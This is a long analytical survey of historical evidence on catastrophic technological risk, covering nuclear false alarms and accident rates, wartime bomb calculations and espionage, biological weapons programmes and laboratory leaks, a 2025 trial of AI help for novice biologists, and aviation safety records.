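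On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

Secrecy makes any count of such incidents too low. The public did not see Jones's memo until 2013 and heard little about the submarine or Petrov until after the Cold War. The public knows much less about incidents in the other nuclear-armed states.

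### Danger or working safeguards

Pessimists see the three incidents as times the world nearly suffered a disaster, while optimists see them as times a safeguard worked. The two groups accept the same facts but disagree about what keeps complicated systems safe.

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the pessimists a theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after studying the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. Their parts interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A reactor has both properties, whereas a university has plenty of unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled, so people have time to sort out a mistake. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device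 is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

A group of researchers at Berkeley disagreed. They had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and fast but have few serious accidents. They attributed this safety record to backup systems, constant training, a habit of learning from mistakes, and leaders who put safety first.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on American nuclear command in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The case should have favoured the Berkeley group, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to prevent an accidental war, and none had occurred. If Perrow was right, the archives should contain many incidents that nobody had predicted, including some that the safety systems had caused.

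Sagan describes two false alarms during the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault rang the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had started. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida, and commanders could be sure the report was false only when no explosion followed. The operators had been running a training tape of such an attack when a real satellite came over the horizon.

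In both cases, something the military had installed to make the country safer created a new way to start a war by mistake. Sagan also found that officers had reason to play down failures because a frank report could end a career. As a result, the military learned less from its mistakes than the Berkeley theory assumed. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. However, the system had never had the accident he thought it prone to, and the optimists can reply that somebody or something stopped the sequence of events in each of his cases.

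The argument has lasted because the record is consistent with very different levels of risk. The chance of an accidental war depends on the number of near misses and the chance that each one leads to war. Suppose there have been ten serious near misses, all independent. If each had a 50% chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 1 in 1,000, so 50% is almost certainly too high. If each had a 10% chance, we would get through all ten 35% of the time, and if each had a 1% chance, 90% of the time. The record fits both 10% and 1% reasonably well, but ten more such incidents would bring a 65% chance of war if the risk is 10% each and a 10% chance if it is 1%.

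For each incident, an analyst can ask what else would have had to fail, and whether the same cause could have made it fail. At Goldsboro, one event undid several safeguards at once, so their failure rates can't be multiplied as if they were independent. That makes the incident more alarming than a list of the bomb's safety devices would suggest. The 1983 alarm may have been less dangerous than in the popular version, in which Petrov alone saved the world. He had no authority to launch anything. His superiors would have had to believe him, ground radars would have shown nothing, and the Soviet leaders would still have had to order an attack. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and relations with Washington were very bad that month. Nobody knows how they would have behaved in those minutes, and an analyst's estimate of the danger depends mostly on what he or she assumes about that.

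### Calculating a risk that had no record

Before July 1945, nobody had exploded a nuclear bomb, so there were no accidents or near misses to count. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a bomb would create temperatures never before reached on Earth. He wondered whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air, until the whole atmosphere burned. Ord recounts that Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the group, was worried enough to tell his superior, and that further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that this could not happen.

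Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later wrote up the argument in a report. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates it to 1946, a year after the first test. The report compares the energy hot air gains when nitrogen nuclei fuse with the energy it loses when fast electrons give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air around them. A fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss.

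The physicists had few measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they treated nearly every sufficiently energetic collision between two nuclei as a reaction and assumed that each reaction released the most energy it plausibly could. They also checked whether hydrogen in steam from the oceans would make matters worse. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered, though only by a factor of about two at the most extreme. Reaching that temperature across a large enough volume of air would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, whereas the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium. Their conclusion was right, but they still asked for further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

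The Castle Bravo test of 1954, by contrast, released about three times the predicted energy, more than a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The device was an early hydrogen bomb that used lithium as its main fuel, and its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 5 megatons, or 5,000 kilotons. They counted on one form of lithium, lithium-6, to react and assumed that the other, lithium-7, would do nothing. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 as well, producing more fuel for fusion. Ord reports that lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat that was outside the declared danger zone.

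In each case, physicists had to choose a value for a reaction they had not measured well. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* set the reactivity of nitrogen close to its maximum, so any error would almost certainly have been on the safe side. The designers of Castle Bravo treated lithium-7 as having no reactivity at all, so an error could only make the explosion bigger. A worst-case calculation can remain valid despite a gap in knowledge that would invalidate a best estimate. For a safety calculation about a technology with no record, it is therefore worth asking which way the answer would move if something had been left out.

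Even a cautious calculation can contain a mistake, and that possibility puts a limit on how low a stated risk can go:

chance of disaster = (chance the argument is sound × chance of disaster if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × chance of disaster if it is flawed)

Suppose a team calculates a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the stated figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so having someone else check the calculation could change the result far more than refining it would.

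Ord uses Castle Bravo to argue that the wartime scientists had not done enough. He thinks we should demand less than a 1% chance of a major error before accepting a risk to all of humanity, yet scientists from the same laboratory later made a major error despite having more time and better knowledge. The example is a fair warning but a weak basis for estimating how often such errors happen, because Castle Bravo is famous for its failed prediction and many other tests went roughly as predicted.

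Ord's history of the wartime programmes contains a better sample, because he describes what each team believed at each stage. British and German physicists both measured graphite wrongly and rejected it as a reactor material. American physicists spent two years assuming that a bomb would use slow neutrons, which would have produced a fizzle. Soviet physicists assumed that uranium should be mixed evenly through a reactor, which made a working reactor seem out of reach. A 1941 British report underestimated the cost of a bomb factory by a factor of more than forty. Most of these mistakes were in basic assumptions that were easy to check, and they lasted because nobody went back to them.

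Wartime secrecy made the ignition calculation harder to check. No outsider reviewed it before the first test, and the people who did the calculation very much wanted the bomb to work. Ord suggests that the project could have asked a second group to repeat the calculation independently and a third to argue as strongly as possible against going ahead. Either group would have been a small addition to a project with more than 100,000 workers.

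### Secrecy, espionage and the speed of rivals

Five countries tried to develop an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and only the United States finished one. Ord treats their efforts as something like a natural experiment in whether a country can keep a powerful technology to itself.

Secrecy started too late to hide the basic idea. German chemists published the discovery of fission, the splitting of the atom, almost at once, and by April 1939 a French team had published evidence that a chain reaction was possible. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues in America to hold back later results, including the finding that pure graphite works well in a reactor. The Germans never corrected their own mistake about graphite and relied instead on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard's secrecy may not explain why the mistake lasted,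 because Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Secrecy could also reveal information. Soviet scientists guessed that America was building a bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing. After the war, the American government removed one revealing sentence from the second edition of its official account, and Soviet readers found it by comparing the two editions.

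Spies got much further. A summary of the British research reached Moscow in September 1941, at about the time that American scientists saw it, and by one Soviet estimate spies eventually supplied 10,000 typed pages. Historians often estimate that the espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Soviet lag was shorter for the hydrogen bomb. In 1953, a year after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion.

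British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew a great deal about the bomb, yet Britain took three years longer than the Soviet Union to build one, so knowledge was evidently not the main obstacle. The American programme cost about $30 billion in 2016 prices, only 8% of it for scientific work. Most of the money went on enormous plants for producing uranium and plutonium, which spies could not steal. The four-year gap between the American and Soviet bombs is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast a determined rival can copy a technology that needs huge factories. A technology that needs little beyond knowledge could spread much faster. Ord guesses that key ideas in AI would leak between two months and two years after a breakthrough, even under security as tight as at Los Alamos, and concludes that developers cannot leave safety research until the end.

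Governments were also bad at judging how fast their rivals were moving. Many scientists joined the American project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had stopped giving its programme priority in 1942. Britain and America did remarkably little spying on the German programme. In the late 1950s, Americans again believed they were falling behind, this time in long-range missiles, although the Soviet Union had decided against a large build-up. But better information would not always have slowed weapons development. Ord thinks the Germans would probably have expanded their programme if they had known in 1942 how much the Americans were spending.

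The timing also depended on individuals. The American effort lost months because Lyman Briggs, who headed the committee in charge, filed away the British report without showing it to his scientists. It sped up after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, came to ask why nobody had replied. A forecaster should not treat the four-year gap between the first and second countries to get the bomb as a constant, because it could easily have been two years or eight.

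### Accident rates for power reactors

The accident rate for nuclear power is the number of accidents divided by the number of reactor-years. Analysts count reactor-years by adding up the time each power reactor in the world has operated, from its connection to the grid until it closed or until today. Few people dispute the total of about 20,000, but the number of accidents depends on the definition of an accident.

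| What counts as an accident | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Average gap with 420 reactors running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large release of radioactive material | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 24 years |
| Severe melting of the fuel, counted by site | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 16 years |
| Severe melting of the fuel, counted by reactor | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 10 years |
| Any melting of the fuel, including in early prototypes | at least 10 | 1 in 2,000 or more | 5 years or less |

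Chernobyl and Fukushima are the two large releases. The next row adds Three Mile Island, where the fuel melted but the containment building held. The count rises from three to five when reactors are counted instead of sites, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011 after the same tsunami. Counting by reactor makes sense for an insurer who has to pay for each one. But it treats the three meltdowns as independent, so a planner who wants to know how often to expect a disaster should count by site.

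People on opposite sides of the debate can quote accident rates that differ by a factor of five and both be factually correct, because they define an accident differently. A family living near a reactor cares about releases of radioactive material, while an engineer can learn more from every case of melted fuel. No accident under any of these definitions has come close to killing 1% of humanity, so the record provides almost no evidence about harm on that scale.

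A single rate for the whole period also hides any change over time. Two of the three sites with severe melting had their accidents in the first fifth of the record, the roughly 4,000 reactor-years up to Chernobyl. The industry may well have learned from its mistakes, but three accidents are too few to settle the question. Even if the rate had never changed, there would be about a 10% chance of at least two of the three accidents falling that early. Pooling all reactors also hides differences in design, regulation and ownership, which are discussed in "How to compare commercial and state-run programmes".

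Because there have been few accidents to count, engineers have tried to calculate the accident rate from the failure rates of a plant's parts. They list the combinations of failures that could melt the fuel, estimate how often each pump, valve and operator fails, and combine the results. In 1975, a study led by Norman Rasmussen for the American regulator used this method to estimate one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The worldwide rate has been three to five times higher, depending on whether we count sites or reactors. This does not quite refute the study, because it covered two American designs. American reactors have run for more than 4,500 reactor-years with one severe melt, and if Rasmussen's estimate were right, there would be about a 20% chance of seeing at least one by now.

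The method's weakness is that the total includes only the paths that somebody thought to list. The designers of Castle Bravo made the same kind of omission. Backup generators are a good defence if they fail independently, but at Fukushima the tsunami flooded nearly all of them at once.

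## What the biological and chemical record shows

Only contagious pathogens spread by themselves, although governments often treat biological and chemical weapons as one subject. A release of such a pathogen can kill people on another continent even if it was too small to notice. A poisonous chemical is deadliest where it escapes and thins out as the wind carries it, so the death toll depends on how much escapes and how many people are nearby.

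The deadliest chemical accident on record happened at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, on the night of 2 December 1984. Water got into a storage tank and set off a reaction that released about 40 tonnes of toxic gas over the city. The state government eventually confirmed 3,787 deaths, some estimates exceed 15,000, and about half a million people breathed the gas. Investigators disagree about how the water got in. Union Carbide, the American company that controlled the factory, blamed sabotage by an employee, while Indian investigators blamed careless pipe-washing and poor maintenance. Two of the plant's safety systems, a refrigeration unit and a flare tower, were out of service at the time. Despite the high death toll, nearly everyone killed lived within a few kilometres of the factory.

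The influenza pandemic of 1918 reached almost every community on Earth. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, put its death toll above 50 million, nearly 3% of the people then alive. Natural disease has therefore passed the threshold of 1% of humanity killed within a decade, and no chemical release has come close. Smaller populations have lost even larger shares of their people. The Western Abenaki, a Native American people with no immunity to European diseases, lost an estimated 98%.

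Some pathogens, however, are not contagious. People with anthrax hardly ever pass it on, so a release of anthrax bacteria harms the people downwind and then stops, like a gas leak. For judging the largest possible harm, anthrax belongs in the same class as poisonous chemicals, separate from contagious diseases such as influenza and smallpox.

### Weapons programmes

According to histories reviewed by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, eleven states ran offensive biological weapons programmes between 1915 and 2000. The Soviet programme was the largest. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, divides it into two periods. From about 1928, Soviet scientists worked with pathogens found in nature. From about 1972, they used genetic engineering to develop strains better suited to war, although their government signed a treaty that same year banning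 biological weapons. Zilinskas lists fifteen agents that they turned into weapons in the second period, some for use against livestock and others, including smallpox and plague, against people.

According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Soviet bioweapons programme occupied five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of them disguised as civilian. The Federation of American Scientists gives staff figures that add up to between 35,000 and 42,000, while Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the programme's civilian arm, put the total at about 70,000. Only 1,000 to 2,000 of the staff were experts on deadly pathogens.

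The outside world learned how big the Soviet programme was only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, and the official documents are still secret. The treaty had no inspection system. The United States began closing its own programme in 1969 and let journalists watch the destruction of its stocks, but this did not reassure the Soviet side. Former Soviet scientists told Zilinskas and a colleague that the secret police had said the American work was continuing and they had to keep up. The case is discouraging for the idea that governments can control a technology by promising to give it up.

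States have rarely used biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 uses or possible uses in 85 years, most of them before the Biological Weapons Convention. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one led to an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, far below 1% of humanity. But no state has used the most dangerous agents that Soviet scientists developed, so the death tolls of past attacks are weak evidence of how many people those agents could kill.

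The best-documented attempt by a private group, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, was much less successful. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should bring about the apocalypse. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and had spent millions of dollars on weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* recounts that the head of its biological work had done graduate study in virology and that another senior member was a doctor. Starting in 1990, the cult sprayed what it believed to be deadly biological agents around Tokyo several times, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. One member who fell into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned showed no sign of poisoning.

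*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with leading members of the cult, some of them on death row. The cult's biological attacks most likely failed because it never obtained a dangerous strain of either agent it tried to use. Bleek thinks it would probably have failed at a later stage even if it had. Asahara, the cult's leader, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

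The cult had more success with chemicals. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The toll was far short of the mass killing that Asahara wanted. The cult expected a police raid and rushed the attack, so the low toll doesn't only reflect how hard chemical weapons are to use.

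### Skill as a barrier

In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explains the difference by saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Researchers call such skill tacit knowledge because people learn it through practice and from colleagues and cannot easily write it down. If he is right, chemical weapons, whose harm cannot spread, are easier to make than biological ones.

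Even people with the right skills may fail if they work together badly. Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that management and the organisation of work hold back large state programmes as well as small groups like Aum. Secrecy makes the problem worse because scientists who are hiding their work cannot freely ask others for help. The Soviet Union could partly make up for this with decades of funding and thousands of scientists, which a cult does not have.

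Aum is still only one case, and an odd one. Its members also looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. Bleek attributes its failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, so a more patient group might do better. The barrier also gives no protection against people who already have the skills. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist who had spent much of his career working with the bacterium. He died before any trial, and some scientists doubt the FBI's case, but if the FBI was right, one trained insider killed more people with a biological weapon than the well-funded Aum did.

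The fears that followed the Tokyo attack were nevertheless exaggerated. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American politicians and political scientists predicted an attack with mass casualties within five or ten years. No such attack had happened a quarter of a century later. The police, however, had failed to follow up an early warning about Aum. After neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings in 1993, officers took samples of what it was spraying, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the underground.

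### Accidents and how investigators traced them

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory. The dispute lasted until *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reported the results of two visits to the city after the fall of the Soviet Union.

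The secret police had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from gravestones, pathologists' notes, a list of families who had received compensation, and interviews with survivors and relatives. They then mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 victims in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, with the military laboratory at its northern end. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Airport records showed that the wind had blown in that direction for most of Monday 2 April and hardly ever during the rest of the month. Five victims who neither lived nor worked in the strip had been attending army reserve classes there, which began on 2 April. Contaminated meat could not explain this pattern.

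Meselson and colleagues could not determine what had gone wrong inside the laboratory. Alibekov told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter, and claimed that hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had blown towards the city. His estimate of the deaths looks too high. Between 1% and 2% of the workers at a factory in the path of the release fell ill, and the same rate across all of Sverdlovsk would have meant 12,000 to 24,000 cases.

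A Soviet plague researcher had come closer to starting an epidemic in 1937. According to Zilinskas, the researcher unknowingly infected himself, travelled to Moscow and passed the disease to two other people. All three died, but local health officials quickly stopped it from spreading further.

The case that may have caused the most deaths is also the most disputed. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared twenty years earlier broke out in China and the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. It killed about 700,000 people, by one estimate. Most of those who fell ill were under 26, because older people had been exposed to the virus before and were partly immune. The strain's genes were almost identical to those of samples from around 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they pass from person to person, so this one had almost certainly been kept frozen in the intervening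 years.

The virus that caused the 1977 influenza pandemic could have escaped from a laboratory or come from a vaccine trial. The virologist Peter Palese wrote in 2004 that the outbreak was thought to have followed trials in which several thousand military recruits received live virus. A trial that goes wrong is a different kind of event from a laboratory leak. Counting the pandemic as a laboratory accident raises the death toll from such accidents from perhaps a few hundred, in the established cases, to hundreds of thousands. Scientists and intelligence agencies also still disagree about the origin of covid-19, which has killed many millions, so nobody can say with confidence what the worst laboratory accident so far has been.

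Genetic evidence also helped investigators in August 2007, when foot-and-mouth disease broke out on a farm in southern England. The disease is highly contagious among livestock but nearly harmless to people. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated among animals, but a government institute and a private vaccine company both used it on the same site at Pirbright, a few kilometres away. Investigators found old, damaged drains there and concluded that the virus had probably leaked into the soil during heavy rain and that construction lorries had carried contaminated mud towards the farm. The disease reached eight farms and cost the government about £47 million and the farming industry about £100 million. Investigators could not establish which organisation had released the virus, so the case is hard to use in the comparison in "How to compare commercial and state-run programmes".

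In 2019, a livestock vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and its exhaust carried live *Brucella* bacteria over the neighbourhood. The bacteria cause brucellosis, a long and painful illness that rarely kills or spreads between people. The first known cases were at a veterinary research institute downwind, where people had the training to recognise the disease. Health officials had found 3,245 people with positive tests by September 2020 and, after testing more widely, more than 10,000 by the end of November.

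### Why no laboratory accident rate is reliable

The number of victims in Lanzhou tripled within three months because officials looked for them. The same problem affects any count of accidents. If laboratories report only some of their accidents, then

true accident rate = reported rate ÷ share of accidents reported

Suppose laboratories report one serious leak per 1,000 facility-years. If they report half of their leaks, the true rate is one per 500 facility-years, and if they report one in twenty, it is one per 50. Nobody knows what share of leaks is reported, and the share varies between countries and over time. If a country starts punishing concealment, its reported rate could rise while its laboratories become safer. The number of facility-years is also a guess, because nobody has a complete count of the world's laboratories.

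The known accidents are also an unusual selection. Investigators could trace the 1977 influenza and the Pirbright virus because both strains had disappeared from nature. At Sverdlovsk, a steady wind and an airport's records of it helped them. If a laboratory released a common strain where the disease was already circulating, doctors would probably treat the cases as an ordinary outbreak. Small leaks are easier to miss than large ones, so the known cases probably make leaks look rarer than they are and the average leak look more harmful than it is. But governments also have a motive to hide the worst leaks, as Sverdlovsk shows.

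### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment, and in July 1974 he and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to halt the most worrying work.

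The Asilomar meeting followed in February 1975, with about 140 people, most of them scientists. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead, with stricter controls for those judged more dangerous. The riskier ones required secure laboratories and bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would not be done for the time being. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned this advice into rules for the scientists it funded.

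Biologists have since used the technique in millions of experiments, and companies have sold insulin from engineered bacteria since 1982. No epidemic has followed. We would expect this record if the organisms were never dangerous, but also if they were dangerous and the controls worked, so it gives us no reason to prefer either explanation. Similarly, if scientists refrain from building mirror life and nothing happens, we won't be able to tell from that whether it would have been dangerous.

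In the late 1970s, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health also began relaxing its rules within a few years. If only strict controls had kept ordinary experiments from causing an epidemic, trouble should have appeared as the controls weakened and experiments multiplied, but it did not. The fear of an epidemic was therefore probably exaggerated for routine work with harmless laboratory bacteria. This is not evidence that experiments on dangerous pathogens are safe, because laboratories never stopped taking precautions with those.

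The organisers of Asilomar also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists were then starting to apply genetic engineering to weapons, in the programme Zilinskas describes. If the feared outcome is an accidental epidemic, recombinant DNA is a good example of a feared technology that turned out well. But some people worried that governments would misuse it, and they were right.

### Estimates of extreme risk

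Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate the chance that an engineered disease would cause human extinction, a much higher threshold than the death of 1% of humanity. Because human extinction has no precedent, they compared estimates from several rough methods.

| Method | Main assumptions | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks | Their guesses are informative | About 1 in 50 (by 2100) |
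| Accidents and misuse in research on potential pandemic pathogens | 1 in 10,000 resulting pandemics causes extinction | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Extrapolation from terrorism | One attack a year, and a tenth of attacks that kill 5 billion people lead to extinction | About 1 in 7,000 |
| Extrapolation from war | A new war every two years, with biological weapons behind a tenth of the worst ones, and a tenth of those leading to extinction | About 1 in 20,000 |

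The highest estimate is more than 10,000 times the lowest. The survey is the least reliable source, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves point out that nobody had checked whether the participants were good at such forecasts.

The research estimate starts from a report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance that an accident in American research would start a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. The result is a yearly chance of a pandemic between 0.016% and 0.8%. No data support the last step, from pandemic to extinction, and they call their figure of 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary". If the true figure were 1 in 100, every result in that row would be a hundred times higher.

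The extrapolations rely on a pattern known as a power law, in which small events are common and enormous ones are rare but not impossibly so. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, the formula is

chance that an attack kills at least *x* people = *x*^(−0.5)

By this formula, 1 attack in 10 kills at least 100 people, 1 in 100 kills at least 10,000, and about 1 in 70,000 kills at least 5 billion. About 1 in 9,000 reaches the lower threshold of 80 million deaths, which is roughly a 1% chance per century if there is one attack a year.

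There are two reasons to think this estimate is too high. First, the rate of one attack a year comes from a list of 66 biological crimes and terrorist incidents, many of which were hoaxes or hurt nobody, and at most two of which killed anyone. Counting only fatal incidents would cut the rate by a factor of about twenty, and the chance of 80 million deaths would fall to about 1 in 2,000 per century. Second, Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite the Tokyo attack as an example with more than 1,000 casualties, which is true only if casualties include the injured, and a curve fitted to injuries will overstate deaths.

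The attacks behind the curve used poisons or diseases that did not spread widely, so their death tolls are no guide to how many people a contagious pathogen would kill. All the historical estimates also assume that the future will resemble the past. Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard this assumption as the estimates' main weakness, because they expect most of the future risk to come from technology that makes advanced weapons available to many more people. The accuracy of the estimates therefore depends heavily on whether lack of skill will continue to stop most would-be attackers.

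### A trial of AI help for novices

AI systems now outscore many experts on written biology tests, which has raised the fear that they could supply the missing skill. Ouagrham-Gormley doubted this in a George Mason University podcast (2024), arguing that new tools, including AI, require new expertise.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a laboratory whether AI models help novices do biology work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the best AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged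 the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the study's main outcome, so the models made no detectable difference. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and tended to get further in the other tasks before failing. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

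Transcripts of the participants' conversations with the models help explain the weak effect. The models gave useful instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes in designing DNA, and novices struggled to get accurate answers from them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. These findings fit Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, but another result counts against the wider claim about skill. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, so some tacit knowledge is evidently easier to pick up without a teacher than experts had expected.

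The trial cannot rule out a substantial effect. The researchers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the central tasks, and chose the number of participants accordingly. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, and it might prefer a reassuring result. But the researchers registered their main outcome before they began and their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, so they had little room to adjust the result afterwards.

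Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, so their trial did not test whether AI would help someone obtain them. Participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. AI companies have released much more capable models since, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants were all beginners working alone for four hours a day. None was in a position comparable to that of the head of Aum's biological programme, who had graduate training, a staff, millions of dollars and several years.

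## What aviation, software and slow-acting products show

People fly, use computers and burn fuel every day, so these technologies have produced far more records of failure than nuclear weapons or pathogen research. The records show three patterns of harm. A bounded accident, such as an air crash, harms only people in or near one machine. In a correlated failure, one fault or attack reaches many machines at once because they run the same software. In slow harm, a product such as leaded petrol injures people gradually while working as intended. None of the cases below killed 1% of humanity within a decade, so they are weak evidence of how likely such a catastrophe is, but better evidence of how people find and correct mistakes.

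### Bounded accidents

Airlines had one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million a decade earlier, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). Over the longer term, passengers' risk of dying has roughly halved every decade. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022 (MIT News, *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*).

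Figures for a single year are less reliable. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, one more than in 2024. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, covers only scheduled flights and counted a drop from ten to four (*Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*). With so few accidents, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 9% of the time.

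Death tolls depend even more on what each source counts. IATA gives 394 deaths on board in 2025, but Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives 67. Boeing covers only jets, and it left out the year's worst crash, that of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad in June, because an international group had classified the cause as undetermined. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the crash killed 241 people on board and 19 on the ground.

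Boeing's figures since 1959 cover nearly a billion flights and 645 fatal accidents, which killed about 31,700 people on board and on the ground. The stricter threshold for a catastrophe, 80 million deaths, is about 2,500 times that total. The deadliest accident, a collision between two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Hijackers killed more, nearly 3,000 people, with four airliners on 11 September 2001. Boeing's totals exclude such deliberate attacks.

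### How airlines learn from crashes

In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other. British investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of thousands of flights, until the metal cracked and tore. They published their findings, the manufacturer strengthened the aircraft, and rival companies used the results in their own designs.

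Governments have since made this cycle routine. An international convention requires them to investigate accidents and publish their findings, with the aim of preventing more accidents rather than assigning blame. Regulators can then order every airline to replace a part or retrain its pilots.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from this cycle. Barnett credits collision-avoidance systems, training and the work of safety agencies, but his study measured results, not causes. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* puts the fatal accident rate of the newest generation of jets at about a third of the previous generation's. Redesign probably explains part of that difference, but airlines with better training and maintenance may also be more likely to fly the newest jets.

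Many governments also fail to complete the accident reports they owe. IATA found that they had completed only 63% of those due for accidents between 2019 and 2023. The share was 19% in Africa, which has the highest accident rate. The former Soviet states that IATA groups together had completed 81%, the highest share of any region, but their accident rate is still well above the world average. Completing reports is evidently not enough if airlines and regulators do not act on them.

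Even a serious investigation can come too late to prevent a second accident. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing 189 people, after its software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Regulators let the model keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. Regulators around the world grounded it only after the same software contributed to a second crash in March 2019, which killed 157 people.

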